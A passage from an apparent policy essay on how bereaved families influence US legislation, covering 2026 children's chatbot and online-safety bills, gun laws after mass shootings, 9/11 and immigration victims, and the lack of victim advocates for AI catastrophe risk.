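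The following April, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a milder bill, the CHATBOT Act. It would let minors keep using chatbots under their parents' supervision. AI companies would have to build "family accounts" that let parents see what their children were doing, limit their hours and switch off notifications. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account and would start with the most protective settings. If a child expressed suicidal thoughts, the company would have to direct the child to crisis services and, if there was a family account, tell the parents.

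Days later, Garcia, the Raines and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the two Senate committees handling the bills. Hundreds of other people signed the letter, which Axios published in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. The parents backed the GUARD Act and, without naming the CHATBOT Act, criticised proposals offering "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". OpenAI had already said it approved of the CHATBOT Act.

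The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, with the families present. Fox News attributed the result to their stories, and Hawley said the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". He demanded that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, bring the bill to the Senate floor, and threatened to force the issue if Thune refused.

The parents' testimony is also evidence about which approach would work better. Raine said the dangers of ChatGPT "were not on our radar whatsoever", and a parent who sees no danger has little reason to check a family account. Doe did use parental controls and limited her son's screen time, and neither protected him. An automatic warning about suicidal messages, however, might have alerted Adam's parents, who learned how much he had confided in ChatGPT only after his death. But the families who come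 to Congress are those for whom nothing worked. Parents who noticed a problem and took the phone away in time have no reason to testify, so hearings make parental supervision look less effective than it may be.

### Two chambers, two bills

The House worked on its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into it and approved it in March 2026 on a party-line vote. It included a version of KOSA without the duty of care. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, the package would also require chatbots to tell children that they are not human, stop posing as doctors or therapists, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous conversation.

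In June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, made a deal with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey. The House passed the amended bill on 29 June by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. Several child-safety groups and senators opposed the compromise as too weak. A week before the vote, Blumenthal had called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Members who voted for the bill despite those objections could still truthfully tell constituents that they had voted to protect children online.

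Bereaved parents sat in the front row with photographs when the Senate Commerce Committee took up KOSA on 5 August. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked them to stand, and they called out their children's names, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading August 5, 2026* (2026). The committee then approved KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and two other bills on children and AI by voice vote. KOSA had 75 cosponsors by then.

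That same morning, in front of the same parents, the committee split 15 to 13 along party lines on a bill requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports that the bill would need another vote because too few members attended in person. The parents had come mainly for KOSA, so the comparison is imperfect, but their presence did not stop members from dividing by party on this bill.

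| Bill | Main requirement | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA (Senate) | Platforms owe minors a duty of care | Committee approved it by voice vote, August |
| KIDS Act (House) | Platforms need "reasonable policies" against listed harms | House passed it 267–117, June |
| GUARD Act (Senate) | No companion chatbots for under-18s | Committee approved it 22–0, April |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | Family accounts and parental consent | Committee approved it by voice vote, August |

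At a rally with grieving parents in May, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, promised that KOSA would become law before the end of 2026. On 30 September, just before the Senate left for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked his colleagues to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Paul objected. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt to censor* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bill's authors "genuinely want to protect children" but had written "a Pandora's box of unintended consequences".

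Paul could block the shortcut but could not defeat the bill by himself. Thune could schedule an ordinary vote, which KOSA would almost certainly win, but it would take days of floor time at the end of a session for a bill that House leaders had said they would not accept. Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads the KOSA effort, has been just as firm that the Senate will not accept the House's version. As of 9 October, members of both chambers were still calling the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Supporters' remaining hope for this Congress was the short session between the November elections and early January.

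### What the disagreement is about

The parents' opponents mostly accept that children have been hurt. They disagree with the parents about what a law should do, and several of their objections are serious.

#### Free speech and the duty of care

The House bill would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs, much of which is already illegal. KOSA's duty of care also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety, which legal posts can contribute to. Opponents fear that companies would delete useful material, such as advice on healthy eating or information about being gay, to avoid lawsuits.

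KOSA's supporters say it regulates design choices, such as feeds that encourage children to scroll for hours, rather than speech. This argument is convincing for endless scrolling but less so for video recommendations, because whether they harm a child depends largely on what the videos contain.

Objections come from the right and the left. Besides Paul, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute called KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech" (Liu 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and sponsor of a chatbot privacy bill, fears the Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ teenagers. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, told The Record that the definition of reasonable care could change from one administration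 to the next. Molak's testimony is good evidence that Instagram failed her son, but it has little bearing on how a future regulator would interpret a vague standard.

#### Age checks

A company can't protect minors without knowing which users are minors. House members long favoured holding platforms responsible only when they actually knew a user was a child. Josh Golin, who runs the advocacy group Fairplay, says this let platforms accept a ten-year-old's claim to be older. The House has now agreed to a stricter standard, which also holds platforms responsible when they should have known.

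Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replies that companies will protect themselves by checking everyone's age. He predicted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that they would use driving licences, passports or face scans. The GUARD Act goes further and requires age checks for chatbot users, including adults. The EFF points out that many people have no current identity document and that databases of them attract hackers. It similarly objects that the CHATBOT Act's family accounts would create large archives of children's private conversations.

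#### Preemption

The House committee's March version would have overridden state laws on the same subject. The June deal made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, and The Record credits bereaved parents with a pivotal role in the negotiations. The parents had also made KOSA popular enough for the White House to use it in bargaining over another issue. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that month that the Trump administration was offering to support KOSA and two other measures if Congress would preempt state AI laws.

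#### Whether the laws would work

The broadest case against the current bills is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a "clear need" for chatbot rules, but thinks legislators are copying methods that already failed on social media: age checks for everyone, vague definitions of harm and outright bans.

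Ambrose would instead have parents mark a child's phone or tablet once, during setup. Apps with adult content would have to check for that mark and block the child, and nobody else would need to prove anything. Companies would also have to handle conversations about suicide properly and meet clear standards before offering professional services such as therapy. A separate ITIF article, *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, objects that a ban treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike.

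The device setting is a sensible idea, and much less intrusive than collecting passports. But it relies on parents to recognise the danger in advance, and the Raines say they did not. It would also do little about a general-purpose chatbot that both children and adults may use. Ambrose's argument about the evidence is stronger. The hearings established that some chatbots had behaved appallingly with some teenagers, but not that banning companion chatbots would reduce suicides, or how many lonely teenagers get some benefit from them.

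### Supporting a bill while narrowing it

Bereaved parents have made it politically risky to oppose a children's safety bill in public. Delaying the bill or weakening its text is much less risky, because few voters follow committee amendments and everyone involved can still claim to support the families.

Companies have adapted to this. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law to protect minors, with notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards, and a procedure for pausing conversations about self-harm and directing the user to help. These protections would address some of what the parents described, but the proposals for minors don't include a ban on companion chatbots or a new right for families to sue.

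McQue reported in September 2026 that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* gives examples of wording that can limit a law's reach. Under Hawaii's bill, a company would be liable under the disclosure rules only if it had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's bill would protect only "an account holder who is a minor", so it might not cover a 14-year-old who uses a free chatbot without registering. Safety advocates call this a loophole. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to the provisions, but on different grounds.

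Some narrow definitions are legitimate. A law that covered every program that can hold a conversation would include customer-service bots and homework tools, and legislators need technical advice to avoid that. But the companies that give the advice benefit from each exemption, and parents may not notice what a definition leaves out until someone tries to sue.

While Congress argued, at least four states had enacted chatbot laws by the end of 2025. Utah regulated mental health chatbots, Maine required businesses to disclose when a customer might mistake a chatbot for a person, and New York and California required companion chatbot companies to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. Garcia praised California for "finally" acting, according to *Senators move to keep Big Tech’s creepy companion bots away from kids*. Ambrose's figure of nearly 100 for August 2026 counts state bills introduced,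 many of which will never pass.

Congressional committees have also been rewriting bills. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) noted that when the committee approved Markey's bill in August, it removed families' right to sue under it. A month later a House committee took up a bill by Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, to ban social media for children under 16. It replaced the ban with a requirement that parents consent before platforms process those children's data, and approved the bill. Houchin reintroduced the ban as a new bill.

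Hawley has said that only the voices of victims can break the technology industry's influence over Congress (The Washington Times, 2026). The unanimous vote for the GUARD Act supports his claim about public votes, but the parents' record in private negotiations is mixed. They helped save state laws in the House's June deal but could not get the duty of care back into the bill. Molak, who had spent four years telling House members about the worst days of her life, said in August that her side had "never been in this good a position".

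## Why victims did not keep gun policy bipartisan

Grieving parents were not enough to unite the parties in 2013, when Congress failed to tighten the gun laws. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children, aged six and seven, and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The victims were as innocent as Cari Lightner, and nobody defended the killer. Several of the parents went to Washington to lobby senators, as MADD's founders had. Francine Wheeler, whose son Ben had died, gave the weekly presidential address in Barack Obama's place.

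They supported a modest proposal by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online. On 17 April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Democrats and their independent allies voted 50 to 5 for it, and Republicans voted 41 to 4 against it. Toomey later said that some Republicans had not wanted to be seen helping Obama.

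Most Republican voters supported background checks on all gun sales. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) cites a 2022 Gallup poll in which 90% of Republicans and 97% of Democrats favoured them. The parties were 7 points apart in that poll but 82 points apart in the 2013 Senate vote. Polls probably overstate support, since Maine's voters narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2016, but they can't be wrong by enough to explain that difference.

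Opponents also had a reply that Candace Lightner never faced, because her demands matched the failures behind her daughter's death. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' group, pointed out in 2013 that the Newtown gunman had not bought his own weapons, so a background check on the buyer would not have stopped him. Kantack and Paschall (2017), in *How the Gun Control Debate Stalls Policy Progress*, argue that gun-control supporters invite this reply whenever they present a bill as the answer to the latest shooting. The reply is a weak argument against background checks, which could prevent other killings, but it lets a senator sympathise with the parents and still vote no.

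### Attacks on the families

In court, "standing" is a person's right to have a case heard. Meyer and Bourdon apply the idea to politics in *Social Movements and Standing in the American Gun Debate* (2020). They argue that audiences now decide whether to listen to a victim based on which side the victim takes. Joe Walsh, a former Republican congressman from Illinois, tweeted that the Sandy Hook parents were partisan, that their "15 minutes is up", and that people could attack them "just like anyone else".

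Others claimed that the shooting was a hoax and the parents were political plants. Believers harassed the families for years. A Florida woman went to prison for threatening to kill Leonard Pozner, whose six-year-old son Noah had died at the school. In 2022 juries in Texas and Connecticut ordered Alex Jones, a broadcaster who had spread the claim to a large audience, to pay more than $1 billion in damages, mostly to victims' relatives. The claim probably changed no votes in the Senate, but it made speaking in public much more dangerous for bereaved parents.

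In February 2018 a former student killed 14 students and three staff at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. This time many survivors were teenagers who could speak for themselves, and several were used to performing on stage. Meyer and Bourdon think the students kept the public's attention longer than the Sandy Hook parents because they organised quickly, stayed united and were harder to dismiss as seasoned political actors. At a televised meeting a week after the shooting, the NRA's Dana Loesch told them that nobody should deny them a voice because they were young, then said she was there to represent the NRA's five million members.

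Education Week (2018) reported that by the time the students marched on Washington in March, their political critics had stopped treating them with deference. Some people called the students "crisis actors", and a forged video showed one of the leaders, X González (then known as Emma), tearing up the Constitution.

Conservatives also found Parkland victims who supported their side. Kyle Kashuv, a student who opposed his classmates' proposals, became a regular guest in conservative media. Andrew Pollack, whose daughter Meadow had died, campaigned for better school security and spoke at the 2020 Republican convention.

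The students won in Florida, where the Republican legislature acted three weeks after the shooting. It raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous, under what supporters call a red flag law. The movement achieved nothing comparable in Congress at the time, as NHPR reported in *Thousands gather at March for Our Lives rallies nationwide* (2022).

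Sato and Haselswerdt (2022), in *Protest and State Policy Agendas*, compared marches and gun bills month by month in all 50 states from 2017 to 2019. Marches for gun control were associated with a greater chance that a state would advance or pass gun control laws, but they did not seem to discourage states from loosening their laws. The association need not be causal, since marchers may have turned out where legislators were already preparing to act. If it is causal, the Parkland students helped supporters of gun control without weakening its opponents.

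### Victims in a legislator's own district

Opioid deaths brought the parties together partly because members of both could meet victims among their own voters. Chen and Kappelman tested whether the same happens with guns. They scored 14,585 state legislators on their votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022, then looked at 90 whose districts had a mass shooting, defined as a shooting that killed at least four people in a public place. Compared with other legislators, those 90 did not measurably change how they voted.

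The result rules out an average shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a smaller one is still possible. The scores also compare legislators with colleagues in the same state, so they could miss the effect of a shooting that moved a whole legislature. Voting is also a late stage to look for an effect. Kim and colleagues found a response to local opioid deaths, but they counted bill sponsorships, which party leaders police less closely than votes.

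Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators who had represented the site of a mass shooting. One, a Republican, said party leaders had warned that speaking about gun control would make the next election more expensive to defend, at "$1,000,000 per Tweet". The researchers could not confirm the threat, but they did confirm that the legislator tweeted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting. By contrast, Newtown's Republican legislators supported Connecticut's strict new gun law. Mitch Bolinsky voted for it, and John McKinney helped negotiate it. The legislature's Democratic majority could have passed a law without them.

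In March 2023 an intruder killed three children and three adults at the Covenant School, a Presbyterian school in Nashville, Tennessee. Bill Lee, the state's Republican governor, was a family friend of two of the adults killed, and proposed a limited red flag law. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 72% of registered voters supported such laws, as did half of the Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's movement. Melissa Alexander, whose son survived the shooting, was a lifelong Republican who had taught both her children to shoot when they were five. Christianity Today's *Covenant Families Frustrated by Tennessee’s Failure to Pass New Gun Laws* (2023) reports that Alexander and other parents met more than 20 legislators. It says some were sympathetic in private but then publicly ruled out supporting them.

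Republicans blocked several versions of Lee's proposal, according to Axios' *Covenant School families plead for Tennessee lawmakers to act during special session* (2023). The special session that Lee called in August ended without a vote on a red flag law. Chris Todd, a Republican who wanted more armed people in schools, said that without a gun, the attacker would probably have run the children over with a car.

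The parents were as well suited as anyone to persuade Republicans. Lee could have done more, since he never lined up sponsors and hardly campaigned for the idea. But the parents concluded from their defeat, convincingly, that they needed to get involved in primary elections. The primary usually decides who wins a safe Republican district, and a legislator may have less to fear there from disappointing bereaved parents than from disappointing gun owners.

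### The law Congress passed after Uvalde

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black shoppers in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Members of Congress returned from their districts saying voters were demanding action, and within a month of Uvalde they passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. In *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades*, Fram (2022) calls the act a direct result of the two shootings.

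In 2022 the Senate approved the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans joining every Democrat. In the House, all 220 Democrats voted for it, while Republicans voted 193 to 14 against, according to Ballotpedia's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022*. The law was not bipartisan in the strict sense, because only 31% of voting Republican senators and 7% of House Republicans supported it. Many more House Republicans had supported gun legislation in 1993, when 54 voted for the Brady Act, a background-check law named after James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman had badly wounded.

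But a Senate bill needs 60 votes, not a majority of each party. The 2013 proposal failed with four Republican votes, and the 2022 law passed with 15. Victims who persuade a third of the opposing party's senators may therefore get a law passed, even though the parties remain far apart.

The 2022 law changed little for most gun owners. Dealers' background checks on buyers aged 18 to 20 now included juvenile records and could take up to ten days. People convicted of abusing a dating partner lost the right to buy guns, as abusive spouses already had. The law also clarified which sellers need a federal licence, raised penalties for gun trafficking and gave states money for red flag laws. Most of its $13 billion went to mental health programmes and schools. It did not ban the kind of rifle and high-capacity magazine used in both shootings or require a background check for every private sale.

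Republican leaders in the House still urged members to vote no. Fortune (2022) quotes an email in which Steve Scalise, their second-in-command, called the bill an attempt to "slowly chip away" at gun rights. Most of the 15 Republican senators were in no immediate danger from such criticism. Four were retiring, eight would not face voters until 2026, and only two were running for re-election that autumn.

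One of the eight was John Cornyn of Texas, the lead Republican negotiator. Delegates at his state party's convention booed him during the talks. In May 2026 he lost his primary runoff to Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. *John Cornyn Only Has One Person to Blame* (Vespa, 2026), a conservative column, attributes his defeat to his support for gun control. *Ken Paxton defeats John Cornyn in Texas U.S. Senate GOP runoff* (Birenbaum, Guo and Martinez, 2026) observes that Paxton's wing had been gaining on the party's old guard for years, so gun control can't be the whole explanation. But if other Republican senators believe Vespa's account, the next bereaved parents will have more trouble finding one willing to negotiate.

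### Experiments on gun victims

Researchers disagree about whether mass shootings bring Democrats and Republicans closer together on gun control. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) summarises work by the political scientists David Barney and Brian Schaffner, who found that Democrats became more supportive of gun control after a mass shooting and Republicans less so, so overall support did not change. Other researchers, using much the same surveys, have found that people living near a shooting become more supportive whatever their party. There is also some evidence that school shootings in particular make Republicans more supportive.

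The victim's identity makes a small difference to support for gun policies. In *Portrayals of gun violence victimization and public support for firearm policies*, Berryessa, Sierra-Arévalo and Semenza (2022) gave 3,410 American adults an invented news article about one person killed with a gun. They varied the victim's race, sex, age, mental health and prison record, and whether the death was a street killing, a mass shooting, a suicide or an accident. Participants rated 12 gun policies from 0 to 100.

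Support was about 3 points lower, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, when the victim was Black than when the victim was white. This was true for policies on who may own a gun, how people buy and sell guns, and how owners carry and store them. Socia's survey on distracted driving found the opposite, but it concerned a different kind of law and took place during the protests of August 2020, so it would be unwise to generalize from either result.

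The type of death mattered more. Compared with reading about a street killing, reading about a suicide lowered support for rules on sales, and for rules on carrying and storage, by 7 to 8 points. Reading about a mass shooting raised support by 3 points, and only for rules on who may own a gun. The researchers asked how much participants supported each policy as a way to reduce the kind of violence in the article, so some may simply have doubted that a given rule would prevent suicides. The victims who get the most news coverage are also unrepresentative, because suicide is the most common kind of gun death. Every participant read about a victim, so the experiment can't show whether reading about one increases support.

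Researchers have also studied whether politicians should talk about a particular shooting at all. Two weeks after the 2011 shooting of Representative Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona, the psychologists Erin Burgoon and Marlone Henderson showed 112 people a supposed interview with their own member of Congress. UT Austin News' *On Gun Control, Citizens Support Politicians Who Point to Big Picture* (2013) reports that when the interview was set in Washington, people were less supportive of a member who cited the shooting than of one who cited crime statistics. When it was set in the member's local office, the choice made no difference. With so few participants, the study is at most weak evidence.

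Kantack and Paschall expected that an abstract argument about safety would help gun control more than a debate over a specific policy and shooting. In 2017 they showed 660 people recruited online an abstract argument for "common sense gun reform", a specific argument for expanded background checks, or neither. Some also read a reply from the other side. In the whole sample, none of the arguments had a statistically significant effect on support for background checks. Among the 224 conservatives, the abstract argument raised support by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale compared with no argument, and the specific one raised it by 0.15. The difference between the two arguments' effects could easily be due to chance.

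This result is not evidence against using victims, because both arguments began with the same sentence about the Orlando and San Bernardino shootings and neither mentioned a victim. The researchers' follow-up is more discouraging for gun-control campaigners. *Does “Politicizing” Gun Violence Increase Support for Gun Control?* (Kantack and Paschall, 2020) reports an experiment that ran just before and just after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting. Arguments for background checks did not work at either time, though arguments against them became less effective after the shooting.

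### Widows and "angel families"

Four New Jersey women whose husbands died in the attacks of September 11, 2001, pressed for an independent inquiry into why the government had failed to prevent them. Reporters called the women the Jersey Girls. President George W. Bush's administration resisted at first, but Congress set up the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, with five members from each party. Two years later, large majorities of both parties voted for the intelligence reforms the commission had inspired.

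By then the widows had endorsed Bush's opponent, John Kerry. Other relatives of the dead had spoken at the Republican convention, including Debra Burlingame, whose brother captained one of the hijacked planes. In 2006 the conservative writer Ann Coulter accused the four widows of enjoying their husbands' deaths. She complained more broadly, in her book *Godless*, that liberals chose grieving people as messengers so that nobody could answer them.

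Coulter's insult to the September 11 widows was vile, but her complaint has some merit. Losing a husband in the attacks gives a woman authority to demand an explanation, but no special knowledge of how to organise the intelligence services or whom to elect. Politicians who supported MADD in the 1980s benefited from the same advantage that Coulter resented. Yet Coulter did answer the widows, in a bestselling book, and so did Burlingame. The widows were best protected from criticism while they were asking for an inquiry, and much less protected once they had chosen a candidate, just as Lightner's protection had weakened when she went to work for restaurants.

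Republicans have their own victim-advocates on immigration. Supporters of Donald Trump call the relatives of people killed by unauthorised immigrants "angel families", and several parents of these victims spoke at the 2016 Republican convention. The Laken Riley Act of January 2025 is named after a Georgia nursing student killed by a man who had entered the country illegally and later been accused of shoplifting. It requires the government to detain unauthorised immigrants charged with theft and certain other crimes. Like Jessie's Law on opioid records, it addressed a specific failure that preceded the death.

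Every Republican who voted on the final bill supported it, as did 12 of the 47 Democratic senators who voted and 46 House Democrats. The Senate vote on guns in 2022 was similar, but with the parties reversed. In both Senate votes, one party was united and a quarter to a third of the other joined it.

Families disagree here too. After an unauthorised immigrant killed the Iowa student Mollie Tibbetts in 2018, her father, Rob, publicly asked politicians to stop using her death to promote views she had opposed. Many Democrats think stories like this are used to blame millions of people for one man's crime. Gun owners feel similarly blamed when a mass shooting leads to new rules for them.

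### Six causes compared

The table sets guns, the September 11 inquiry and immigration crime beside the three causes that kept more support from both parties.

| Cause | Issue ownership before the victims spoke | Who is blamed | Who pays for the remedy | Organised opponents | Does each party have its own victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driving | Neither party | Drunk drivers | Mostly convicted drivers | Restaurants and the alcohol industry, on some laws | Yes |
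| Opioids | Neither clearly | Drug makers and dealers | Taxpayers and drug makers | Mostly residents near proposed clinics | Yes |
| Children online | Neither | Technology companies | The companies, and users who face age checks | The companies and digital rights groups | Yes |
| Guns | Each party identified with one side | The killer; for one side, weak gun laws too | Gun buyers and owners | The NRA and other gun owners' groups | Yes |
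| September 11 inquiry | Republicans, on national security | The hijackers, then federal agencies | The agencies and the administration | The administration, at first | Yes |
| Immigration crime | Republicans, on border enforcement | The killer, and officials who let him stay | Unauthorised immigrants | Immigrant-rights groups | Yes, but Republicans feature them far more |

The last column explains very little. Some bereaved gun-control supporters are Republicans, but that did not help them in Nashville. Public anger at the offender does not explain the difference between the cases either, since mass shooters are at least as hated as drunk drivers.

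Organised opposition matters, but how much it can spend is a poor guide to whether an issue stays bipartisan. Technology companies can spend far more than the NRA, yet the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act almost unanimously. The companies lack a large body of voters who feel that an attack on the product is an attack on them. The NRA has such voters, and they are concentrated in one party.

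The best explanation combines two of the differences. Each party had already taken a side, and the remedy would burden innocent people who mostly supported one party. Gun rules and immigration enforcement both fit this explanation. The 2022 gun law also fits, because it placed no new burdens on most gun owners and attracted more Republican senators than the 2013 proposal. Even drunk driving became harder to legislate on once MADD's proposals affected people who had a couple of drinks with dinner.

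These two differences are hard to separate. Gun owners may have become Republicans because the party defended them, or the party may have defended them because they already voted for it. Comparing states on a single issue helps a little. Republicans controlled both Florida in 2018 and Tennessee in 2023, and both states had articulate victims of a school shooting, but only Florida passed a red flag law, so party control alone does not determine the outcome. Florida's governor, Rick Scott, was about to run for the Senate in a closely divided state, while Tennessee Republicans faced little electoral threat from Democrats.

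Guns are a clear counterexample to the simple claim that sympathetic victims keep an issue bipartisan. But six causes are far too few to measure how much each difference between them contributes, especially since all six are famous. Many other bereaved parents may have campaigned on an issue that neither party owned, without organised opposition, and failed because nobody noticed them.

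## Who can speak for a catastrophe that has not happened

Every campaign described so far began after someone had died. Candace Lightner, for example, learned how the courts treated drunk drivers by asking after her daughter's death. The victims of an AI catastrophe are still undetermined, so none of them can testify now. If advanced AI killed everyone, there would be no parents left to ask what had gone wrong and no legislature to hear them. If people survived but permanently lost control to machines, they could still complain, but passing a law would no longer help them.

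### Why a threat to everyone has no spokesperson

One reply is that everyone is a potential victim, so anyone can speak. Jenni and Loewenstein found that people care more about deaths when the victims make up a larger share of the group at risk. This suggests that the threat of extinction should draw more concern, since extinction would kill the whole group.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two. Some of them may never have thought about the risk before the pollster asked.

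A victim's authority comes from having lived through something the listener has not. When Maurine Molak describes her son's death to a member of the House, the member can't claim to know as much about it as she does. Someone who says that AI may kill them is describing a danger the member also faces, and the member can reply that he has thought about it and isn't worried. Because the danger is shared, no one has a stronger reason than their neighbours to spend years on the cause. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to organise for a benefit everyone will share, because each member can leave the work to others. Bereavement gave MADD's volunteers a reason to act that their neighbours lacked.

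*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The last point is the most plausible, though much of the research behind it concerns how well people remember information about themselves, not what they campaign for. The first is weaker because it relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs, and a large project published in 2022 failed to replicate one of the theory's classic experiments. Fear of death also did not stop Americans from campaigning against nuclear war.

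### Nuclear war: survivors, doctors and a film

The campaign against nuclear weapons had survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to speak for it. In 1946 *The New Yorker* devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six people who survived the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1955 a group of 25 young women with severe burns travelled from Hiroshima to New York for surgery, and Americans followed their progress with sympathy. Survivors of the two bombings, known in Japan as hibakusha, have testified ever since. Their national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

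The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had a serious weakness in American politics because they came from a country the United States had been fighting. Many Americans believed the bombs had ended the war and saved their own soldiers. In the experiment by Majumder and colleagues, American participants offered less to Russian children than to American ones, which suggests how much this could matter. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the survivor Setsuko Thurlow jointly accepted that year's Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the campaign behind the treaty. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The survivors may well have helped make using the bomb unthinkable, but they did not persuade governments to give it up.

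Doctors could describe a future nuclear war as a medical problem even though it had no victims yet. Boston physicians founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961, and the following year its members published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of a hypothetical nuclear attack on their city. They calculated that each surviving doctor would face more than a thousand injured people. People could believe what the doctors said about hospitals without sharing their politics. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov founded an international group with the same message, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Critics then pointed out that Chazov had signed a public denunciation of the dissident Andrei Sakharov, so his medical standing did not protect him from political criticism.

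The campaign against nuclear weapons had its clearest success in Congress after scientists connected the bomb with children already alive. From 1958, parents in St. Louis sent in hundreds of thousands of their children's baby teeth, and researchers found that the teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of weapons tests. In 1963 the Senate approved a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere by 80 to 19, with large majorities of both parties. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened the American and Soviet governments and may have mattered more than the teeth. The treaty protected children from fallout, but the superpowers moved their tests underground, and the world's warhead stockpile kept growing until 1986. This example should worry campaigners who hope that victims of a present harm will lead to rules on catastrophic AI risk, because the treaty addressed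 the harm to children but left the larger danger of nuclear war in place.

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with changing public opinion and policy, and explain why a similar film about AI might have less effect. In 1983 millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so viewers could connect the fiction to something real.

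The film drew a large audience but had little measured effect on viewers' policy views. A team at George Washington University led by William Adams telephoned Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their opinions on arms policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film made nuclear war more prominent in viewers' minds but did much less to change which policies they favoured. ABC had also put George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, on air straight after the film to defend the administration. Reagan himself saw it early and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. People who saw the film and feared nuclear war could still want either fewer weapons or more.

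### Climate change: visible victims and divided parties

Climate change also threatens people not yet born, but it is already harming some who are alive. In 2020 sixteen Montanans aged between 2 and 18 sued their state over a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing energy projects. The oldest, Rikki Held, described drought, fire and floods on her family's ranch. Judge Kathy Seeley ruled in August 2023 that the law violated Montana's constitutional right to "a clean and healthful environment". The state's supreme court upheld the ruling in *Held v. Montana* in December 2024.

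The plaintiffs won partly because Montana's constitution contains that right and the federal one does not. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in 2015 and lost on appeal five years later. The judges accepted that some of them had suffered real injuries but said courts had no power to order the remedy they wanted. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would fail earlier, at the step of showing an injury. The US Supreme Court said in 2013 that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" for a person to sue over it, and even the most pessimistic AI researchers do not say extinction is certainly impending.

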